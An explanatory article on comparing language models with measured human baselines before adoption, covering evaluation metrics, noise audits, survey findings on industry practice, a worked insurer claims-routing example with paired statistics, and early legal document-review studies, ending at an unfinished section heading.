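# Testing language models against measured human accuracy before adopting them

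## Why organisations measure their own people first

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to write replies to instructions. Companies, hospitals and government departments use these models for work that their employees also do, such as sorting letters, reading contracts and answering customers. An organisation usually tries the model out before handing over a task. Some organisations also measure how accurately their own staff do the task on the same cases, and require the model to do at least as well. The staff's result is called a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same cases under specified conditions.

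Suppose a firm receives 10,000 documents a month, and its clerks send each one to a department. The firm wants a model to take over the sorting, and in a test on a sample, the model picks the right department 95% of the time. At that rate it will misdirect about 500 documents a month. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the clerks are. If they are right 99% of the time, they misdirect 100 documents, and the model would make five times as many errors. If they are right 88% of the time, they misdirect 1,200, and the model would cut errors by more than half. A manager who has never measured the clerks' accuracy can't know whether the model would increase errors or reduce them.

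*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held in early 2025 with 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Of these, 13 had trouble deciding what to measure or what would count as a good result, including whether a score of "40% is good or bad". The researchers attributed this to a lack of reference points. Many organisations could obtain one by measuring the accuracy of the people who do the job today, though this costs money and is occasionally embarrassing.

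### The vocabulary of the comparison

A *public benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can run on any model. It is useful for comparing models, but a firm learns little from it about how a model will handle the firm's own letters. A *task-specific evaluation* is a test that an organisation builds from its own work, using its own inputs and definition of a good result. Several of the practitioners who talked to van der Maden and colleagues used public rankings to narrow their choice of model. None reported running a broad benchmark suite on the product itself, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless".

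To score a person or a model, the organisation needs *reference answers*, the answers it will treat as correct. Experts usually decide these, but they disagree. *Adjudication* settles their disagreements through a further review, usually by someone more expert. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used it on a small scale to sort survey answers by industry. Three people labelled each answer independently, and a fourth, more expert person decided the cases where they reached no consensus. If a firm instead uses its clerks' past decisions as the reference answers, the clerks will automatically get a perfect score, and every case in which the model corrects a clerk will be counted as the model's error.

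*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that someone gets right. It can mislead when the cases of interest are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incoming documents are complaints, and a clerk flags 60 documents, of which 40 are complaints. The clerk has raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 complaints, which makes 30 errors and an accuracy of 97%. A program that never flags anything would miss all 50 complaints and still reach 95%.

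For this reason evaluators prefer two other measures when the task is to find something. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are right, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of right items that the clerk flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. *F1* combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The clerk's F1 is 0.73. The program that flags nothing has a recall and an F1 of zero, which reflect its usefulness better than its 95% accuracy does.

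One of the practitioners interviewed chose F1 because it was "the easiest way to have one number" to show to colleagues, who could follow it without knowing exactly what it was. But F1 doesn't show which kind of error a clerk makes more often. A second clerk with the two figures swapped, 80% precision and 67% recall, would also have an F1 of 0.73, but would miss a third of the complaints where the first missed a fifth. If an unanswered complaint is far worse for the firm than a false alarm, the first clerk is better.

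A pass mark on any of these measures is hard to interpret without people to compare it with. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from the real work of seven companies. In one task, an AI system screens 24 CVs, picks exactly six candidates for interview, and passes if its picks reach an F1 of at least 0.6 against a reference shortlist. If the shortlist also has six names, precision and recall are equal, and the system has to get at least four of the six right. Whether that is lenient or severe depends on how many of the six a second recruiter at the same company would have chosen.

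How far two recruiters would overlap is a matter of *inter-rater agreement*: how often two people, or a person and a model, give the same answer to the same case. Raw agreement has the same weakness as raw accuracy, because two people who both say "not a complaint" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

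kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two clerks each flag 60 of the 1,000 documents and agree on 970 of them, their observed agreement is 97%. Two people who each flagged 6% of the documents at random would agree on about 88.7%, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or roughly 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the labelling exercise above, Pan and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.64 between pairs of labellers on the ordinary question of which industry a piece of software served.

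Many tasks have no single right answer to check against, so someone has to grade the work. A *model grader* is a language model that grades in place of a person. It is cheap, but its grading needs checking. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on business strategy and decisions, had people grade 20 consulting cases blind, using the same case texts, transcripts and scoring rubric as the model grader. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. In an expanded check, with three people scoring each transcript, the correlation was 0.89. But in the 20-case check, people gave lower scores than the model grader, especially for quantitative reasoning and communication, and the average gap was 8.5% of the human scores. A model grader can therefore rank answers much as people would and still score them too high. If an organisation used a model to grade the model's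 work while supervisors graded the staff's, it could unintentionally bias the comparison in the model's favour.

The words "under stated conditions" in the definition of a human baseline also matter, because clerks with ten seconds per document and clerks with ten minutes will produce different baselines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. They should also give the time allowed, the resources people could use and any differences between the people's test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why they have none. Ordinary companies have no obligation to record any of this, but a manager who reads "our staff score 90%" would want to know most of it.

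### Why firms rarely know how accurate their staff are

A clerk who sends a letter to the wrong department may hear about it when the department sends it back, but people in many other jobs learn of their mistakes late or never. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) points out that loan officers often wait years to see how a loan turned out and almost never learn what became of the applicants they rejected. In an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same point about insurance underwriters, who set the price of a policy and never find out whether it was right. He said they still grow more confident because experienced people begin to agree with their own earlier decisions and take this agreement as evidence that they are right.

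Kahneman also measured how wrong managers can be about their staff. He and his colleagues developed the *noise audit*, in which several professionals independently judge the same realistic cases and the auditors measure how much the answers vary. "Noise" is their name for variation between judgments that should be identical. The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of a later book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, also called *Noise*, reports that the median difference was 55% between underwriters who priced identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out. According to the book, most of the insurer's executives had guessed 10% or less, and 10% was also the median guess among 828 senior executives in various industries. One executive at the insurer estimated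 that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The percentage is the gap between two people's figures as a share of their average. If one underwriter quotes $7,250 and another $12,750 for the same policy, the average is $10,000, the gap is $5,500 and the difference is 55%. A customer who happened to reach the second underwriter would pay about three quarters more.

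The 2016 article gives the fullest account of the method, which was used in audits at two unnamed financial firms. Managers wrote a handful of realistic case files. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other then spent half a working day putting a dollar value on two to four cases each. They all did this on the same day so that no one could hear about the exercise in advance, and they did not know it was a test of consistency. The researchers calculated the difference between each pair of employees' valuations and averaged the results. Executives had expected an average difference of 5% to 10%, but it was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Even the most consistent case at either firm had an average difference of 34%. Disagreement was about as high among people with five or more years in the job, averaging 46% and 62%.

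Kahneman and colleagues found it more puzzling that neither firm had ever considered reliability an issue. They attribute this to professionals trusting their own judgment and thinking well of their colleagues, which leads them to assume that a sensible colleague would have reached the same answer. Hardly anyone checks, because each case normally goes to one person.

A noise audit needs no reference answers, so it does not measure accuracy, and everyone in it could agree and be wrong. But it does limit how accurate people can be. If two clerks send 20% of documents to different departments, and each document has one right destination, then at least one clerk is wrong on each of those documents, and their average error rate is at least 10%. A firm whose managers assume that the clerks are 98% accurate could find out in an afternoon, without paying an expert for reference answers, that the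 assumption is false.

The insurer's 55% does not apply to every office job. Kahneman and colleagues regard work that follows strict rules, such as a bank clerk's, as practically free of noise. Sorting documents is probably noisier than a clerk's work and less noisy than pricing a complicated risk, but an organisation would have to measure it to know how noisy.

Kahneman used these audits to argue for replacing human judgment with algorithms, because an algorithm always gives the same answer to the same case. He and his co-authors count several hundred contests between people and algorithms over 60 years, with the algorithms more accurate in about half and roughly level in the rest. But the algorithms they recommend are formulas that add up a few variables. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and practitioners told van der Maden and colleagues about models that worked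 "two times in five". An organisation that finds noise in its staff's judgments therefore has to measure a language model's consistency as well, because it cannot assume that the model will remove the noise.

### How companies test models at present

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed picture of current practice. They studied AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out several steps of a task using other software. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems, for 30 to 90 minutes each, and collected 306 survey responses from people who build them. Their main results concern the 86 systems in the survey that were in production or in a pilot with real users.

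Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about methods, 74% had people verify outputs, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. The researchers describe this as primary reliance on human evaluation, although respondents could choose several methods and many combined them. Human evaluation of this kind measures how well the system performs, not how well staff would do the same task, though the two are easy to confuse. The experts, operators and users who check the outputs judge whether they are acceptable, but do not do the task themselves for comparison.

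Test sets are scarcer. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five had built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Test sets are scarce partly because they take a lot of work to build. In regulated fields, where public data are lacking, teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. Elsewhere the true outcome arrives late, as with an insurance agent whose mistakes come to light only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A team without reference answers can't score its staff against them either, so teams that lack a test set probably also lack a human baseline.

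Teams do measure speed. In the survey, 80% of respondents named higher productivity as a reason for building the agent and 72% named fewer hours of human work. The interviewed teams commonly compared the agent's total time to completion with that of the alternative, which might be people, older software or a mixture. Some reported that an agent that takes minutes is still ten times faster than a person. Time is easy to record and understand, but comparing times leaves out other things a clerk may do while working, such as noticing that a letter has a page missing.

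Pan and colleagues recruited the teams in this study largely through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, so the sample is not random. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. They warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. If anything, teams that attend events about agents probably test more carefully than the average firm.

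Young companies that sell AI products are no more systematic. Lu and colleagues invited 50 to take part in a survey and surveyed 27 between December 2025 and January 2026, all with ties to one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluation. Nine relied on a small set of model examples that someone inspected by hand, six had A/B tests that fed back into development, and three had a structured test set that ran automatically. At 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that a new version of their product was reliably better than the last, and two reported none. Sixteen named unstable output as a core technical problem, which supports the doubt about noise-free algorithms. The published results contain no figure for people doing the same work. Companies that cannot tell whether a new version is an improvement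 are perhaps unlikely to find out how it compares with a human worker.

Advice to business leaders has begun to address some of this. In November 2025 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, published a primer, *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025). It separates "frontier evals", with which researchers compare models across many fields, from "contextual evals", which an organisation builds around one of its own workflows. The latter are task-specific evaluations under another name. The primer has three steps:

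- **Specify.** A small team of technical staff and experts in the work writes down what the system is for, what success looks like at each decision point and what to avoid. The team then pairs dozens of example inputs with the outputs it wants, which gives a "golden set" of reference answers. Reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version shows the team which kinds of error occur and how often.
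- **Measure.** The team runs the system under conditions close to real use, with real examples where possible and with rare, costly cases added. A model grader may do part of the scoring, provided that an expert audits it regularly. Measurement carries on after launch.
- **Improve.** The organisation logs inputs, outputs and outcomes, sends doubtful or costly cases to experts, adds their judgments to the test, and changes the instructions, data or model accordingly.

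This advice is sound and, judging by the surveys, most of those companies do much less. But none of the steps tests staff on the same cases. The golden set is meant to record the judgment of an organisation's "most skilled experts", so a system's score measures how far it falls short of the firm's best people when they have time to think. It doesn't show how far an ordinary clerk falls short of them under normal working conditions. Once a golden set exists, an organisation can find this out with fairly little extra work by giving the same inputs to staff who did not help write the answers and marking their responses in the same way.

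Organisations can reasonably skip measuring their staff in some cases. Some systems do work that nobody did before, so there is no human accuracy to measure. Others replace a mix of people and older software, as the human resources agent did in one of Pan and colleagues' interviews. Staff accuracy can also be the wrong target. Where a single error can injure someone, a firm may rightly demand more than a tired employee achieves. Even then, the human figure is useful, because a firm that refuses a model for falling short of the ideal keeps its present arrangement, with whatever error rate that has.

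A baseline helps an organisation decide whether to use a system at all, but not how to improve it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom struggled to turn test results into improvements because a low score could come from the instructions, the model or the retrieved documents. Knowing that clerks score 88% does not help an engineer work out which of these to fix.

### How many organisations score their people first

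No survey appears to have counted the organisations that measure their own people's accuracy before adopting a model. The closest figure comes from Pan and colleagues, who asked respondents whether they had compared their agent with a solution that does not use agents. Of those who answered, 38.7% had, which would fit 12 answers out of 31. Another 26% said that no real alternative existed. The remaining third or so had, or may have had, something to compare with but made no formal comparison.

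The 38.7% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these respondents that measured their own people's accuracy before adopting a model. It includes comparisons with existing software as well as with people, and comparisons of speed and cost as well as accuracy. It would also count a team that tested its staff a year after launch. The true share must be smaller, and could be very small. Published cases cannot provide a better estimate, because a firm that measures its staff and dislikes the result has little reason to publish it.

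## How to run and read the comparison: a worked example

A fictional insurer receives 200,000 claims a year. Clerks read each claim and send it to one of a dozen departments, such as motor, travel or personal injury. If a clerk picks the wrong one, the claim usually comes back within a few days, and the extra handling costs about £50. A few mistakes cost far more. Court papers may sit on the wrong desk until the deadline for a reply has passed, or the wrong department may pay a suspicious claim without checking it. The insurer estimates that these serious errors cost £5,000 each on average. It is considering using a language model to route claims and wants to compare the model with the clerks first.

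### Drawing the claims

The insurer draws 1,000 claims at random from the past year's 200,000. Managers picking claims by hand would probably choose ones they remember, which are rarely typical. A full year also covers both winter storms and summer holidays. The engineers use other claims to write and adjust the model's instructions, because testing the model on those same claims would overstate its accuracy.

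Claims that arrive together tend to be alike, so a sample from one busy week, though easier to collect, contains less information than the same number of unrelated claims. One hailstorm can produce hundreds of dented cars, and a model that can route one of those claims can probably route them all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests with groups of related questions. On one reading test, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure) was three times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping.

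The "true figure" can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The insurer cares about generalized accuracy because it will be routing new claims, not the 1,000 in the test.

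A random sample contains few rare cases. If one claim in 500 consists of court papers, the sample will include about two. The insurer therefore collects 300 sets of court papers from the past few years, does the same for other costly kinds of claim, and scores these separately. Mixing them into the main sample would distort the result, because court papers would make up 23% of the test but only 0.2% of the work. It is better to choose these cases by what a mistake would cost than by how hard they look. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models.

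### Settling the right answers

Two senior claims handlers each route all 1,000 claims without seeing the answers of the other handler, the clerks or the model, which might sway them. A third handler decides the claims they disagree on. At three minutes a claim, the first two need about 100 hours between them, and their time is probably the largest expense of the exercise.

Before starting, the insurer needs a written rule for claims that could reasonably go to either of two departments, such as a car accident on holiday. It can accept both answers or insist on one. Without this rule, some of the "errors" it counts will only be differences of opinion.

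### Testing the clerks and the model

The clerks should work as they normally do. The insurer adds the test claims to the ordinary queue, unmarked, over several weeks, and spreads them across everyone who does routing, including new starters. Clerks who knew which claims counted would take more care, and the baseline would be higher than their everyday accuracy. If they usually phone customers about unclear forms, they should be able to do so during the test, or it will understate their accuracy. Old claims also need cleaning, because a note or stamp on the file may show where the claim went the first time.

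The model gets the same claims and documents. The engineers fix its version, instructions and settings beforehand, and count one answer per claim, as they would in actual use.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

Next, before seeing the scores, the insurer writes down what result would lead it to adopt the model. Otherwise, a manager who liked the model could nearly always find some measure on which it had done well.

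The model will be cheaper than the clerks, so the insurer would accept it even if it were slightly less accurate. The largest drop in accuracy the insurer will accept is called the non-inferiority margin. The idea comes from drug trials, where a new treatment with milder side effects may only need to work nearly as well as the old one. The insurer sets the margin at one percentage point. A drop that large would mean 2,000 more misrouted claims a year, which would cost £100,000 at £50 each. The insurer expects to save several times that in wages. It also requires that the model's errors cost no more in total than the clerks' errors.

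The insurer could also run a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for models by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The insurer could give the same claims to two randomly chosen groups of clerks. If the analysis found a clear difference between the groups, something would be wrong with how the insurer had run the test.

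### Reading the accuracy result

The results come back as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff right** | 870 | 40 | 910 |
| **Staff wrong** | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Staff score 91% and the model 93%. Over a year, a difference of two points would mean 4,000 fewer misrouted claims. But another random sample would have given somewhat different figures, so the insurer needs to know how much of the difference could be due to chance.

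Staff and model did equally well on 900 of the claims, where both were right or both were wrong. The difference comes entirely from the other 100, of which the model got 60 right and the staff 40. The standard error of the difference is

√[(60 + 40) − (60 − 40)² ÷ 1,000] ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1.0 percentage point

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, so here it runs from about 0.0 to 4.0 points. If an insurer repeated the comparison many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

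*McNemar's test* uses the same 100 claims. If staff and model were equally accurate, each of these claims would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

chi-squared = (60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0

If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. However, the formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation based on coin tosses gives 5.7%. The evidence is weak, because whether the result counts as significant depends on which calculation is used. The model is probably more accurate than the clerks, but the insurer shouldn't be very sure of it.

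### Why the same claims should go to both

Suppose the insurer had kept only the two totals, 91% and 93%, or had tested the clerks and the model on different claims. It would then have to combine two separate standard errors, about 0.9 points for staff and 0.8 for the model:

√(0.9² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.2 points

The unpaired interval runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points. It includes zero, so the insurer could no longer say the model was ahead.

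The paired interval is narrower because some claims are hard for both the clerk and the model. Both will probably get a form with a missing page wrong, for example. If they work on different samples, one may get more of these forms by chance, and the interval has to be wide enough to allow for that. When both work on the same claims, this source of luck cancels out. Pairing helps more when the same claims tend to be hard for both. For the insurer, it narrows the interval as much as adding nearly 500 claims to an unpaired test would, and it requires only that the answers be kept claim by claim. Miller recommends pairing wherever practicable, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, runs paired tests on a table with one row per test item.

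Even with pairing, 1,000 claims are too few to detect a two-point difference reliably. Miller gives a formula for how many questions a test needs, and in one worked case about 970 are enough to detect a three-point difference four times out of five. If the insurer's model really is two points better, a test of 1,000 claims would reach significance only about half the time, and the insurer would need almost 2,000 to reach it four times out of five.

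### Applying the margin

The insurer's rule requires the whole 95% interval to lie above −1 point, so the model can pass without being better. The interval starts at about zero, so the model passes. It would also have passed using the unpaired interval.

A model can match the staff's accuracy and still fail this rule. If the 100 disputed claims had split 50–50, staff and model would have had identical scores, but the interval would have run from about −2 to +2 points, and the model would have failed. The insurer would have learned only that 1,000 claims were too few to rule out a shortfall of more than a point, not that the model was worse. To give an equally accurate model a four-in-five chance of passing, the insurer would need nearly 8,000 claims. It may prefer to accept a wider margin, but it has to decide that before the test.

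"We found no significant difference" is a much weaker claim than non-inferiority, although people often treat the two as the same. A test on 50 claims would rarely find a significant difference between a good model and a fairly bad one. If finding no significant difference were enough, someone could show that a model was as good as the staff by testing only a few claims.

### Counting the cost of errors

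So far every error has counted the same. The insurer now sorts them by what they would have cost.

| | Ordinary errors at £50 | Serious errors at £5,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** (90 errors) | 88, costing £4,400 | 2, costing £10,000 | £14,400 |
| **Model** (70 errors) | 63, costing £3,150 | 7, costing £35,000 | £38,150 |

The model makes fewer errors, but they cost more than two and a half times as much. On 200,000 claims a year, the gap would be £4.75 million, or £23.75 a claim. A clerk who costs £20 an hour would have to spend more than an hour on each claim for the savings in wages to cover that gap. The model passes the accuracy condition but fails the cost condition, so under the rule the insurer does not adopt it.

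The insurer would reach the same decision even if its £5,000 estimate for the cost of a serious error were wrong by a factor of ten. The model makes 25 fewer ordinary errors than the staff but five more serious ones, so the total costs are equal when a serious error costs £250. Above that, the staff are cheaper.

This result depends on nine claims. Seven serious errors against two is a large ratio, but if staff and model were equally prone to serious errors and never made them on the same claim, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The insurer should check the separate sets of costly cases before it gives up on the model. If the model also does badly on those, the doubt mostly disappears. If it fails on only one kind, such as court papers, the insurer might leave those to the clerks and give the model the rest, provided it can reliably identify them first.

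### Errors that never appeared

Suppose the model sent no claim in the sample to a closed department. The insurer still can't conclude that this never happens. If the error occurs in a share *p* of all claims, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 claims is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, under which the true error rate after *n* cases without such an error could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For the insurer, which handles 200,000 claims a year, that could mean as many as 600 misdirected claims. If each cost £5,000, they would cost up to £3 million a year.

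The separate sets of costly cases are useful here as well. The random sample contains only about two sets of court papers, too few to show much about how the model handles them. If the model correctly routes all 300 in the separate set, the rule of three puts its error rate on court papers at no more than about 1%. The insurer receives around 400 a year, so it should expect the model to misroute at most about four of them.

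The rule assumes that next year's claims will resemble last year's. If a new kind of claim appears after the insurer draws the sample, no sample of old claims, however large, can set an upper limit on the error rate for the new kind.

### When the reference answers are wrong

The senior handlers will make mistakes too, but random mistakes do little harm to the comparison. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and the errors favor neither staff nor the model. Staff would then score about 88% and the model about 90%. Both scores understate true accuracy, and even a perfect model could score only 97%, but the gap between staff and the model is still almost two points.

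Mistakes that favour one side are much more damaging. The senior handlers probably trained the clerks, or learned the job in the same office, and may share their habits. Suppose that on 10 of the 60 claims where only the model was right, the handlers made the same mistake as the clerks. The insurer would mark those 10 in the clerks' favour, and the disputed claims would split 50–50. If this happened on 20 claims, or 2% of the reference answers, the split would be 60–40 in the clerks' favour and the model would appear to be two points worse than them.

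The bias is greatest if the insurer uses the clerks' own answers as the reference. The model's score would then fall from 93% to somewhere between 87% and 90%, depending on how often it made the same mistake as the clerks.

The insurer can reduce the problem by asking someone from outside the office to review the 100 disputed claims again, without saying which answer came from whom. It should not review only the claims that the model got "wrong", because some of the model's answers would turn out to be right and its score would rise, while the clerks would not have had the same chance. The review should also include some claims on which everyone agreed, since it would otherwise miss mistakes that the clerks, handlers and model all made.

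### The alternative annotator test

Some tasks, such as rating how sympathetic a letter to a bereaved customer is, have no right answer that experts could determine. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace the people who make such judgments. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases that they have all judged. It sets each person aside in turn and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the others.

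Suppose handlers A, B and C each rate the same 100 letters as good, acceptable or poor. To compare A with the model, the insurer counts, for each letter, how many of B and C gave the same rating as A and how many gave the same rating as the model. Suppose A matches more of them on 10 letters, the model matches more on 6, and they tie on 84. Ties count for both, so A does at least as well as the model on 94% of letters and the model does at least as well as A on 90%, which puts A four percentage points ahead.

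The test then asks whether A's lead is reliably smaller than an allowance, written ε, for the fact that models are cheaper. With ε at 0.15, or 15 points, the calculation is

t = (0.04 − 0.15) ÷ 0.04 = −2.75

where the second 0.04 is the standard error of the lead. This is low enough for the model to "win" against A, even though A did slightly better. The insurer repeats the procedure for B and C, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

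With ε at 0.10, *t* would be −1.5 and the model would not have won, so the choice of ε matters a lot. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are trusted experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers, reasoning that a model saves more when it replaces someone expensive. In their experiments, almost every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value the user can justify. Someone used to a one-point margin on accuracy may find 15 points very generous, although the two margins measure different things.

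On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of instructions. A pass on one task did not carry over to similar ones. For example, on a set of skin images, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

The test has known weaknesses. On one scale, people gave the top score 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top score would nearly always tie, and would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to the rarer answers. A firm could also help a poor model pass by comparing it with careless people, so the researchers ask users to publish how well the people agreed with each other.

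Few offices have the same three people judge every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to cases judged by different people, as long as each case has at least three human answers. The procedure repeatedly draws a random set of cases with three human answers each, swaps one of the three for the model's, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if, at 95% confidence, the swap increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. If agreement among people is 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.20, and agreement with the model included must stay above 0.78.

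Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of data. With the best instructions for each model, 95 of 201 pairings passed. One set of photographs had independent correct labels, so they could check the test's verdicts. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. They advise against using it when agreement among people is below 0.2, since a model that answers at random can start to pass once agreement falls below 0.1.

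Both tests reward agreement with people, so if all the handlers share a mistaken habit, a model that copies it will do better than one that avoids it. The paired comparison is the better choice for routing claims because the insurer can establish the right answer. Calderon and colleagues also have a version for such cases, which replaces the other people's answers with the correct ones and sets ε to zero. This version can show differences that an average hides. For example, if a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

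### Current guidance on the statistics

Most published guidance is for people who compare models with one another. Miller derived the formulas for that purpose, but they work just as well when one side of the comparison is a team of clerks. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide for public comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is partly for organisations that deploy AI, and covers setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The February report on statistical models is more mathematical, and recommends a method that estimates both how hard each question is and how able each model is. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. An insurer comparing only two sides on 1,000 claims can do without it.

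The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start and to match real conditions of use as far as is practical. It also says that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", which a score from three volunteers would not be. But it does not explain how to build a custom test or interpret the results, and the insurer needs help with both. NIST (2026) has since announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems that users can adapt to their own applications.

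Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual intervals are too narrow because they account for the choice of questions but not for the wording of the instructions or the choice of model grader. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the usual standard error was 57% smaller than one that also accounted for the choice of instructions and model. In a test of whether answers were safe, it was 43% smaller. Adding questions does not fix this, because it does not reduce the variation from wording and graders.

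The insurer avoids most of the problem because it has reference answers, and so needs no model grader, and because it will use exactly the instructions it tested. Its interval is valid only for that version of the system. If the engineers try ten sets of instructions on the same 1,000 claims and report the best score, part of that score will be luck. When Messing simulated a developer who did this with ten versions, the reported score was 0.26 points too high on a scale of 1 to 5. If the model fails and the engineers rewrite its instructions, the insurer needs a new sample of claims for the second test, with new reference answers and another round of routing by the clerks.

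## Document review in lawsuits: finding out how much lawyers miss

Lawyers compared how well people and software sort documents long before language models existed, because American lawsuits require so much of this work. Before a trial, each side can ask the other for documents on a given subject, and the other must search its files and hand over whatever fits the request. Lawyers call this process *discovery* and call a document that fits the request *responsive*, which for most purposes means relevant.

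Reading everything is expensive. In one case described in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009), reviewing 1.6 million documents cost about $8.50 each. Federal rules require a lawyer to certify that the response follows a "reasonable inquiry", and an incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer. The rules also require courts to limit searches that cost more than they are worth. A side that hands over too much mostly wastes time and money, although it may also give away confidential letters. If it hands over too little, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing documents were damaging. Lawyers therefore usually care more about recall than precision.

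### Estimating recall from a sample

Precision is easy to check by reading the documents the lawyers selected. Recall also depends on how many relevant documents they missed, and nobody has read the documents they didn't select. The usual solution is to read a random sample of those.

Suppose a company has a million emails. Its lawyers select 10,000, of which 8,000 are relevant. They then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 at random and find five relevant ones. That is 0.5%, which suggests that they missed about 4,950 in all:

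recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 4,950) ≈ 62%

But five relevant emails are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of left-behind emails that are relevant runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the lawyers may have missed between 1,600 and 11,500 relevant emails, and recall could be between 41% and 83%. The estimate is also very sensitive to mistakes by whoever reads the sample. If that person overlooked five more relevant emails, the estimated recall should have been 45%.

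### Keyword searches in a train accident case

The best-known early measurement came from a lawsuit over a San Francisco train that failed to stop at the end of the line. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well two defence lawyers and two paralegals could find relevant documents among just under 40,000, using keyword searches on an IBM system. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. A paralegal ran the searches and a lawyer read the results and asked for changes, repeating this until the lawyer confirmed in writing that the search had found enough.

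Blair and Maron then took random samples from the parts of the remaining files where they most expected to find relevant documents. The lawyers who judged these samples did not know they came from outside the search results. Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The recall figure is an upper estimate because it leaves out any relevant documents in the parts that were not sampled.

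The searchers had failed to guess the words that other people would use. Roitblat and colleagues recount that the railway's side wrote about "the unfortunate incident" while the victims' side called it an accident or a disaster. The lawyers had little chance of noticing the problem because they saw only the documents the searches found, and about four-fifths of those were useful. The paralegals were not to blame. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves for five of the requests, their average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

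One critic, the computer scientist Gerard Salton, argued that broader searches would have found more documents, though with lower precision. He was probably right, but lawyers who believe they have already found 75% of the relevant documents have no reason to broaden a search.

### Repeating Verizon's review

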